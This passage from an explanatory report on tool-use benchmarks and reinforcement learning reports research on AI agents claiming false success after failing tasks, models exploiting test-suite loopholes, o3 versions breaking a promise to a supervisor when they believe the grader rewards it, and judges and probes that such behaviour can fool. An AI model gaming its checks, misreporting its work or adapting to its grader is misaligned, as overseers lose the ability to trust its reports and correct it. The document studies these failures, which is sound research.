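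GPT-5 passed because it never made the booking. If it had, the database would have changed and the run would have failed the database comparison, even though the policy allows new bookings. The booking would still have satisfied the task's written assertions, which forbid only cancelling or changing the old ticket.

On the same task, Mistral's model promised the customer a forbidden cancellation and a $100 certificate, and offered her a flight it had made up. The conversation ended just as she confirmed. Nothing had changed, and the model passed too.

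Cao and colleagues count the missing cancellation as a failure to act on a promise, although the model had no turn in which to act. They classify a Kimi run that ended too early as the judge's mistake. Such cases are few, but they make the execution-consistency figures less reliable than the others.

When the goal is an unchanged database, an agent can pass without doing anything useful. Kimi passed one such task after confusing a customer's Philadelphia-to-LaGuardia booking with a trip from Newark to Orlando. It never opened the right reservation.

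### Software tests and maintainers

Programming benchmarks have a similar problem, because the tests they run on a model's modified code can require more than the task does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. A model that has memorized the original fix from its training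 data can pass such tests more easily than one that solves the problem independently. OpenAI no longer reports scores on this benchmark.

Tests can also accept code that a project wouldn't want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Their reasons for rejecting AI patches included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which the standard is whether a maintainer would merge the code. According to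 Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which cover style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour.

### Claims of success after a failure

A corrupt success passes the state check, but other runs fail it while the agent tells the user that everything went well. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success* and looked for it in 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight families of models, of which 1,730 had failed. Software sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's last message, such as "successfully" or "I'm unable to".

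| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 11% |
| Telephone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

In 44% of the failures, the agent either handed the task over or admitted that it hadn't completed it, and the remaining 20% were unclear. The share of false successes among failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

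Advani compared the labels with human judgement on 200 failures and found that they agreed in 91.5% of cases. But the sorting rule uses only the wording and the benchmark's verdict. If an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone and truthfully reports the cancellation, the rule labels this a false success. It also does so when a simulated customer's error caused the failure. The figures therefore include some agents that did the wrong thing but described their actions accurately.

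The rate may be low for the telephone company because the customer can look at the phone and see whether it works. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes.

A second dataset does not depend on wording. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, some agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". These runs came from older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out two types of agent that always write "success".

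### Why judges believe the agent

If the true state is unavailable, a developer might ask a language model to read the conversation and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested how well five judges could tell false successes from real ones, using *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

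Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.640, when it didn't see the agent's last message, and 0.576 when it did. Four of the five judges did better without the last message, though some only slightly. Sonnet scored 0.632 when told exactly what the task required, so missing information about the goal wasn't the main difficulty. Newer models may do better.

Advani attributes this to judges treating a confident ending as evidence of completion. Three judges gave failed runs with confident wording a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower than failed runs in which the agent admitted the problem. A perfect judge would have scored both groups equally. Some difference is natural, since an admission makes a failure easy to spot, but a judge that verified the database changes wouldn't need the admission.

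Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges remained poor when they couldn't see the last message. Advani also reports scores near 0.5 on AppWorld, where the judges saw only lists of calls, and concludes that they mistook long lists for progress. But that test is less informative than it looks, because it compared false successes with admitted failures, and a judge that correctly marked every run as failed would also have scored 0.5.

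A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did better, reaching about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and a version trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa. Rewriting admitted failures in a confident style also fooled both classifiers and judges, changing about 20% to 25% of their verdicts.

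Advani's judges were weak mainly at noticing failures. Cao and colleagues' checks of their GPT-5 judge suggest that it was usually right when it reported a violation, but the checks didn't measure how often it missed one.

### Rewards for solved sub-questions

A judge that accepts confident endings as true would reward them in training, so a reward based on what the tools return looks safer. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, built 2,215 training tasks for such a reward. Each task is a question that divides into sub-questions with known answers. With GPT-4o's help, they created a tool for each sub-question, merged overlapping tools, and added extra arguments and irrelevant tools to make the choice harder. The tools are ordinary Python functions that run locally and return the known answer when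 the arguments are valid. Software can therefore identify which calls solved a sub-question without requiring a prescribed sequence of calls.

If the model makes p calls in a step and solves q sub-questions, it receives

R = 2q / (p + 1).

Ye and colleagues compared this reward with three alternatives: precision alone (q/p), completion alone (q), and the product of the two (q²/p). The next table shows all four rewards for a step with three open sub-questions.

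| Output | Precision, q/p | Completion, q | Product, q²/p | Ye and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 1 solved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 calls, 3 solved | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 calls, 3 solved | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

A reward based only on precision is the same for solving one sub-question as for solving all three, and every further attempt risks lowering it. A reward based only on completion never penalises an extra call, which might solve another sub-question. Accordingly, Qwen2.5-7B left tasks unfinished when Ye and colleagues rewarded only precision, and overused the tools when they rewarded only completion. Rewarding the product of precision and completion also worked less well than their own reward, which they attribute to large jumps between the product's possible values.

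When the model stops calling tools and gives a correct final answer, it receives a reward of 1/(t + 1), where t is the number of sub-questions still unsolved. A correct answer earns 1 if the model has made all the necessary calls, but only 0.25 if three sub-questions remain. This discourages answering from memory. However, a sensible extra call, such as one that double-checks a result, lowers the reward for each step as much as a pointless one.

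Training with GRPO and this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's combined precision and completion score on new tasks of the same kind from 26.0% to 46.8%, but raised its success rate on τ-bench only from 5.9% to 6.9%. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, improved from 23.5% to 49.5% on the new tasks and from 10.1% to 23.4% on τ-bench. The training tasks contained no conversations with a user, and the reward had no term for unwanted changes to stored data.

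## What training does to an imperfect check

RL keeps changing a model towards outputs that the check accepts, so training can make a previously accurate check inaccurate.

### Reward and success

Take a check that gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. Let p be the model's success rate, a the chance that a failure passes, and b the chance that the check rejects a success. Successes contribute (1 − b)p to the average reward and failures contribute a(1 − p), so

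expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If a and b stay fixed and add up to less than 1, the expected reward can rise only if p rises, and the errors only slow learning. With p = 0.6, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.62. In a large GRPO group, a success would then get an advantage 1.44 higher than a failure on average, compared with 2.04 under a perfect check, so the training signal is about 71% as strong.

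But *a* is an average over the failures a model produces. An execution check rejects a call to a nonexistent tool but accepts a call that invites the wrong Leo, so *a* rises if the second kind of failure becomes more common. The table shows two ways training could raise the expected reward from 0.62 to 0.80. In the middle column, the model produces passing outputs more often, in the same mix as before. In the last column, it has learned new failures that pass the check.

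| | Before training | More of the old passing outputs | New failures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Success rate | 60% | 73% | 50% |
| Share of passing outputs that succeed | 87% | 87% | 56% |

A developer can't use the reward to distinguish the last two columns. A rise in *a* doesn't prove harm either, since it occurs in both. The developer has to look at the bottom row, which requires a fresh sample with known outcomes.

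### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

The last column is an example of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual form, the law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a precise condition for when this can happen in RL. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π, here a version of the model, under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

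J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable. With the check as J₁ and task success as J₂, the example is hackable because 0.62 < 0.80 for J₁ and 0.6 > 0.5 for J₂.

If the set of policies includes every possible mixture of outputs, a single false pass is enough to make a check hackable. Suppose one model succeeds half the time and otherwise writes calls that the check rejects, for an average reward of 0.5. Another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise writes the false pass, so it earns a reward of 1 despite succeeding less often. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Nearly every check in the earlier sections is therefore hackable, but a developer can't tell from this definition whether training will reach the worse policy.

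*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which does depend on the result of training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference. In the example, the correlation between passing and succeeding is 0.71 before training and 0.25 after the model has learned the new failures. The initial correlation doesn't limit how bad an output can be if the reference policy never writes it.

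### Learning from a noisy verifier

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, started from the easier case, in which a and b stay fixed. They derived two corrections. The first replaces the reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejection −0.14. Successes then average 1 and failures 0, as they would under a perfect check. GRPO would cancel this correction because it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

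The second correction needs only b. It weights the update by b for a passing output and by b − 1 for a rejected one, here 0.2 and −0.8. These weights average 0 for successes and −0.7 for failures, so on average training works by making failures less likely.

When Cai and colleagues added artificial errors to the reward at these rates, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with a perfect check. They then used a real rule-based check for mathematics, which tends to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. To estimate b during training, they sent a random fraction of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that judges answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

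| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based check | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule, with appeals to TinyV | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Appeals plus the second correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

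Appeals should reduce false fails, but used alone they lowered accuracy in three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers. The judge did worse than the rule everywhere and left the Llama model below its starting level. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model could learn to write such a phrase without getting better at mathematics.

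The corrected runs did best in all four models, but I̶t is not obvious that the correction itself deserves the credit.

If the error rates are fixed, the uncorrected reward already pushes the model in the right direction on average, as the formula above implies. The corrected runs also skip GRPO's usual normalisation, which may explain part of their gain.

Errors that depend on the output can do more damage. In another test, the check accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats but 45% in others. Although a + b never exceeded 0.65, training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with each of the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

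Appeals also miss false passes, because the estimate of b treats every accepted answer as correct. In the earlier example, re-examining every rejected output gives an estimate of 60/(60 + 620) = 8.8% before training and 50/(50 + 800) = 5.9% after the model has learned new failures that pass. The check would therefore seem to improve, even though the true b is 10% both times and false passes have increased.

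### What a model learns before it exploits a check

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how a model's reward diverged from its success on the task. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes. A complete suite measured how well the programs worked.

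The score on the incomplete suite climbed to 0.86, while the score on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. If both figures were pass rates, *a*, the share of wrong programs that pass the incomplete suite, would have reached at least 0.84. A developer who kept the version with the highest reward would have ended up with a model much worse at programming than the one at step 100.

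Beigi and colleagues also showed the model a fixed set of solutions at regular intervals and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the check would accept it, and why the check might accept it if it was wrong. Two other language models scored the answers. The model's ability to judge correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the check's verdict at step 47, and its ability to explain the loopholes at step 103. Sustained exploitation, meaning that at least 25% of outputs exploited the check in two consecutive evaluations, began only at step 164.

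Beigi and colleagues call this combination of abilities PRIME. A model's PRIME score is the share of known exploits for which it gives strong answers to all three questions. The score predicted later exploitation. Among versions that exploited the check in under 5% of outputs, those with a low score exploited it in 5% of outputs 20 steps later, and those with a high score in 37%.

The model's written reasoning omitted about a third of the understanding of loopholes that direct questions revealed, although asking how a failure could pass may itself suggest the idea. The model also became more candid about the known exploits. In its reasoning, it described 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40 and acknowledged that 74% were wrong at step 200.

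These abilities seem to contribute to the exploitation. When the researchers removed the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activations, exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a setting without the check barely changed (61% to 59%). But ordinary failures increased. The study covers only programming, with loopholes the researchers already knew about.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

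A model that can predict a check's verdict doesn't necessarily act on the prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

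Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents described only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the models had no examples to imitate. If each copy adopts the style it associates with the grader, a wish to please users can't explain the difference. Describing only the grader's preference had not worked, because models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

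The main experiment used four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training.

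In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents stated about the grader | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty, while OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

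The effect of the beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A late version that kept its promise under the second set of documents would look honest in a test, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

The evidence has some gaps. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase during training was smaller and inconsistent. The trend might also arise because later versions absorb the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for it. They validated the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. None of these results come from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

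Anthropic's researchers found a similar dependence on grading, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They deliberately trained a version of Claude in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests only when a grader was clearly visible and the prompt included a notice that it would be graded.

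Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, over a collection of separate tricks. For example, if a developer spreads 1,000 rewarded outputs over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn about 10 rewards, whereas attention to the grader can earn rewards in all 100. *Physics of RL* finds the same in a toy model, even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough. This is awkward for tool use, because developers have good reasons to train on many different tools.

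### Telling noise from exploitation

A false pass may be noise, an error unrelated to anything the model has learned. It may be accidental exploitation, in which the model repeats a habit that earned rewards, such as always inviting the first Leo in the contacts, without representing the check. Or it may come from reward-seeking. The cause is seldom clear from a single output, but the three respond differently to training and to a change in the model's beliefs.

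| Cause | During training | If only the model's belief about the check changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Success and reward rise together, but learning is slower | No systematic change |
| Accidental exploitation | Failures that pass become more common | Little change |
| Reward-seeking | Success and reward agree or diverge, depending on the check | Behaviour follows the new belief |

Records of reward and success can therefore show that a model exploited a check, but not why. In the ToolPO runs, for example, the reward assigned by a judge rose while measured success fell. This could happen whether the model had learned a habit or was seeking reward. Written reasoning about the grader is stronger evidence of reward-seeking, though a model can act on a belief about the grader without stating it.

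Closing a loophole doesn't settle whether a model has learned more than isolated habits, because a model that moves to another loophole may have found it by trial and error during further training. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader while leaving the reward alone avoids this problem. Under that test, models trained to cheat do seem to learn more than isolated habits. Højmark and colleagues found that the effect of beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its reward, and from 2 to 15 points in a similar version of Kimi K2.5.

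### Cheating rates in current models

Public tests from late 2026 show that cheating rates vary widely between models. The security startup Gray Swan tests AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

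CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives higher figures. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, the next model had 39%, and Grok had 78%. The Opus 5.5 figure is nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test, so such figures are more useful for comparing models within one test than for estimating how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

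AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts any action outside the scope of a task or against its explicit rules as cheating. It describes its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the language model that reviews the transcripts may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that training techniques, as well as capability, substantially shape this behaviour. The wide spread in rates among leading models fits that view, but the rates don't show whether a model cheats to seek reward or out of habit.

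### Optimising against a set of plausible rewards

One response is to stop treating the proxy as the only possible reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's outputs, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In standard deviations of the true reward, the improvement over the reference is at least

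r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the rise in the proxy reward, in standard deviations of that reward, and χ² measures how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one.

If outputs differ only in whether they pass the check and whether they succeed at the task, the two trained models in the first table have very different guarantees despite having the same m. For the model that writes more of its old passing outputs, χ² equals m², so the second term disappears and the formula guarantees a gain of 13 percentage points in success, which matches the actual gain. For the model with new failures, the formula allows a loss of up to 20 points, and the actual loss was 10. Training on this bound would therefore reject the second model even though its reward is just as high.

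The bound can also undervalue real progress. If success rose from 60% to 70% with a and b unchanged, the guaranteed gain would be about zero. A developer has to choose r without observing the true reward, and accurately estimate how far the distribution has moved. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy. Their policies had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

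### Better checks

Beigi and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, repairing the check. At step 180, when about 40% of outputs exploited the flawed check, they copied the model and continued training with different rewards.

| Reward after step 180 | Result |
|---|---|
| Two of the three loopholes closed | The remaining one accounted for 85% to 91% of exploits and appeared in 49% to 61% of outputs after 60 steps |
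| Complete test suite | Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps, then to 3% |
| Complete suite for 80 steps, then the original check | Exploitation returned to 25% within 22 steps |

The complete check quickly stopped the model from using the exploits, but a partial repair mostly shifted the model to other exploits. The PRIME score stayed above 0.7 under the complete check, so the model could still explain the exploits it had stopped using. When the old check returned, exploitation became common more than seven times as fast as in the original training. A developer who repairs a check partway through training may therefore do better to restart from a version of the model that hasn't yet learned the loophole.

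Other improvements add evidence about how the model reached its answer, as Proof-of-Use does with cited passages and the interpretability company Goodfire does with the model's activations. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles and could open a forbidden answer file. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe that detects signs of cheating in the activations, and reports that this sharply reduces cheating. It has tried the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. Once the probe affects the reward, it becomes part of the check, with an a and b of its own, and training could favour forms of cheating that the probe doesn't detect.

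## How far gains on these checks carry over to deployed use

A fine-tuned model can do worse in deployment than in testing even if it never exploited a check. Users may bring harder tasks than the test contained, or their tools may be less reliable. A lower score on a more thorough test therefore doesn't prove that the simpler check was misleading.

Let P be a model's pass rate on a check, S₀ its true success rate on the same tasks, S₁ its success rate on the tasks that users bring, and S₂ its success rate on those tasks with the tools and users of the real service. Then

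P − S₂ = (P − S₀) + (S₀ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂).

The three differences are check error, harder tasks and changed conditions. In the first section's example, the developer's model passed the check on 85% of outputs and succeeded on 75%. Suppose it would succeed on 60% of users' tasks in the test environment and 52% in the real one.

| Source of the drop | Change | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Check error | 85% to 75% | 10 |
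| Harder tasks | 75% to 60% | 15 |
| Changed conditions | 60% to 52% | 8 |

A perfect check would have removed only 10 points of the 33-point drop. In practice, a developer sees P and a score on some fuller test, which has its own check error.

### The same models on BFCL and τ²-bench

Zhan and colleagues developed SLCA, which trains tool calls and replies on separate rewards, and tested their models on BFCL and τ²-bench. They used BFCL's single-turn requests, leaving out the abstention tests, and all three τ²-bench domains, with one attempt per task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs, in per cent.

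| Model and training | BFCL, single-turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, SLCA | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 41.0 ± 1.0 |
| 7B, SLCA without schemas in the tool simulator | 68.8 ± 0.5 | 36.2 ± 2.0 |
| 7B, SLCA without the detailed reward for calls | 69.1 ± 0.5 | 34.5 ± 1.4 |
| 7B, standard GRPO | 68.4 ± 0.1 | 31.9 ± 3.0 |
| 7B, ToolPO with a judged reward | 24.6 ± 0.9 | 30.4 ± 2.2 |
| 8B, standard GRPO | 67.0 ± 0.3 | 34.7 ± 2.4 |
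| 8B, ToolPO with a judged reward | 62.4 ± 0.9 | 44.3 ± 1.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, SLCA and standard GRPO are 1.4 points apart on BFCL but 9.2 apart on τ²-bench. ToolPO and standard GRPO are 44 points apart on BFCL but only 1.4 apart on τ²-bench. In these comparisons, the gap between two models on BFCL is a poor guide to the gap between them on τ²-bench. ToolPO's low BFCL score is associated with the unclosed tool calls described earlier. These evidently hurt its τ²-bench score less, though Zhan and colleagues don't explain why.

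BFCL was of some use as a guide, since the best and worst of the first four models in the table also had the highest and lowest BFCL scores. But a developer might reasonably have dismissed a BFCL gain of 1.4 points.

Three runs are enough to support some of these comparisons. The gap between SLCA and standard GRPO is about five standard errors on each benchmark. The two reduced versions of SLCA rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, but their differences are only about one standard error, so the reversal could be noise. The reversal is much clearer among the 8-billion-parameter models, where ToolPO scores 4.6 points below standard GRPO on BFCL and 9.7 points above it on τ²-bench, both differences of more than five standard errors. The standard errors are rough because they come from only three runs, and every run used the same tasks and the same kind of simulated customer. The models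 were also small, so the results don't show how strong the link is for large ones.

The link is weak partly because single-turn BFCL doesn't measure what an agent tells the customer. When Zhan and colleagues stopped rewarding reply quality, the 7-billion-parameter model's BFCL score barely changed, from 69.8% to 69.4%, but its τ²-bench score fell from 41.0% to 36.2%.

The two methods also rank in opposite orders on τ²-bench and BFCL's longer, multi-turn tests. The 8-billion-parameter ToolPO model scored higher on τ²-bench, but it got 0.8% of the multi-turn tests right, compared with 8.2% for standard GRPO.

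Large released models show similar disagreements. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the retail and telephone parts of τ²-bench, BFCL's multi-turn tests, and 89 tasks from MCP-Atlas. MCP-Atlas uses real servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

| Model | BFCL v4, multi-turn | τ²-bench | MCP-Atlas |
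|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 71.4 | 84.3 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3 | 92.0 | 65.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 33.4 | 68.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30.4 | 52.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9 | 89.9 | 61.8 |

GPT-5.2 scored slightly below Qwen3-Coder-30B on BFCL but 37 points above it on τ²-bench and 45 points above on MCP-Atlas, so GPT-5.2 seems unlikely to be the weaker model at multi-turn tool use. The expert reviews described earlier found that BFCL's multi-turn grading marked some correct responses as failures, so grading errors may explain part of GPT-5.2's low score.

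Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled scores for a broader set of ten models, mostly from 2025, in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*. Scores on BFCL v4 and the telephone part of τ²-bench are also only loosely related across these models, with a correlation of about 0.25. The sample is small, and the scores come from several organisations that may have used different settings.

### A case where fine-tuning carried over

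Fine-tuning can also improve scores on tests other than the one closest to the training data. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 30,395 examples, kept the requests and starting data of three benchmarks out of training, and got large gains on all three.

They kept an example only if software could confirm its outcome. For existing systems, such as simulated apps and online shops, they built examples in this order:

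1. A model explores the tools from a saved starting state, and software records what changed or what information came back.
2. A language model writes a user request for that outcome.
3. Software restores the starting state, and a model carries out the request with some guidance from the exploration.
4. The example survives if the new run reaches the recorded outcome and passes further checks on the calls and the reply. The guidance doesn't appear in the training text.

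Yuan and colleagues also generated 191 new environments, each with its own data, rules and tools, and wrote executable tests for each task. Some tasks combined two to four environments. In one such task, the agent reads a note about a supplier in one system and uses it to update a reminder in another.

After SFT, the researchers reused the generated environments for *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one output over another. Software restored a saved point in the middle of a task, the model tried alternative next steps, and each attempt ran to the end. This produced 1,150 pairs, each with a step that led to success as the preferred output and a step that led to failure as the rejected one.

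| Training of Qwen3-Coder-30B | BFCL v4, multi-turn | τ²-bench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 52.4 | 16.9 |
| SFT on Toucan, a larger public dataset | 41.9 | 77.7 | 22.5 |
| SFT on the new examples | 60.6 | 85.1 | 52.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 62.8 | 88.2 | 56.2 |

Toucan shows that gains can also carry over unevenly. It raised the τ²-bench score by 25 points but the MCP-Atlas score by less than 6. Even within τ²-bench, the score on telephone tasks rose from 36.0% to 89.5% while the score on retail tasks fell from 68.7% to 65.8%.

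Yuan and colleagues also trained separate models on each kind of example. The order of the results depends on the benchmark.

| SFT examples | Number | BFCL v4, multi-turn | τ²-bench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From existing systems | 13,824 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 28.1 |
| From single generated environments | 8,026 | 54.5 | 82.0 | 29.2 |
| From combined environments | 8,545 | 46.6 | 83.4 | 47.2 |

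A developer who chose among these datasets by BFCL score would have picked the one that did worst on the other two benchmarks. The datasets differ in size as well as kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining environments. Training on all three together gave the best result on every benchmark.

### What changed in the calls

To see what lay behind the averages, Yuan and colleagues compared the original model and the SFT model on 1,116 individual tasks.

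| Test | Tasks | Failure became success | Success became failure | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 114 | 23 | 10 | 13% |
| τ²-bench, telephone | 113 | 74 | 4 | 10% |
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 800 | 304 | 58 | 24% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 40 | 6 | 40% |
| All | 1,116 | 441 | 78 | 21% |

The new model completed 441 tasks that the old model had failed, but failed 78 that the old model had completed, about a fifth of the old model's successes. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of these gains and losses are due to chance. Still, someone who replaces the old model with the new one should expect some requests that used to work to fail, even when the average success rate doubles.

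On the tasks the model newly solved, its calls changed in different ways on the two benchmarks. On τ²-bench, the share of calls that returned an explicit error fell from 11% to 1% in retail and from 13% to zero in the telephone domain. On BFCL, the model made 86% of the reference calls, up from 56%, and more often passed the result of one call into a later one.

In the MCP-Atlas tasks that went from failure to success, the share of calls with errors rose from 14% to 16%. Calls per task rose from 5.6 to 8.9, searches that returned nothing fell from 37 to 0, and broken final replies fell from 7 to 0. A reward for error-free calls would have missed this improvement, or even penalized it.

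These figures describe only the tasks that improved, so they were bound to look favourable. Yuan and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the 78 tasks that the model lost.

### Longer chains of calls

Three further tests make tool use harder or more realistic, and they help separate the causes of a drop in performance. They cover models from 2024 to the first half of 2026. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

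*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduced FuncBenchGen, a test that varies task difficulty while keeping the scoring rule fixed. It generates functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`. Each function needs values that other functions return, and the model has to work out from the schemas which functions to call, and in what order, to find a three-digit number. The functions are new each time, so a model can't have memorised them. The answer is either right or wrong, which leaves very little room for error in the check.

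Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. The table gives the share of correct answers by the number of calls a task required, averaged over different numbers of irrelevant functions.

| Model | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
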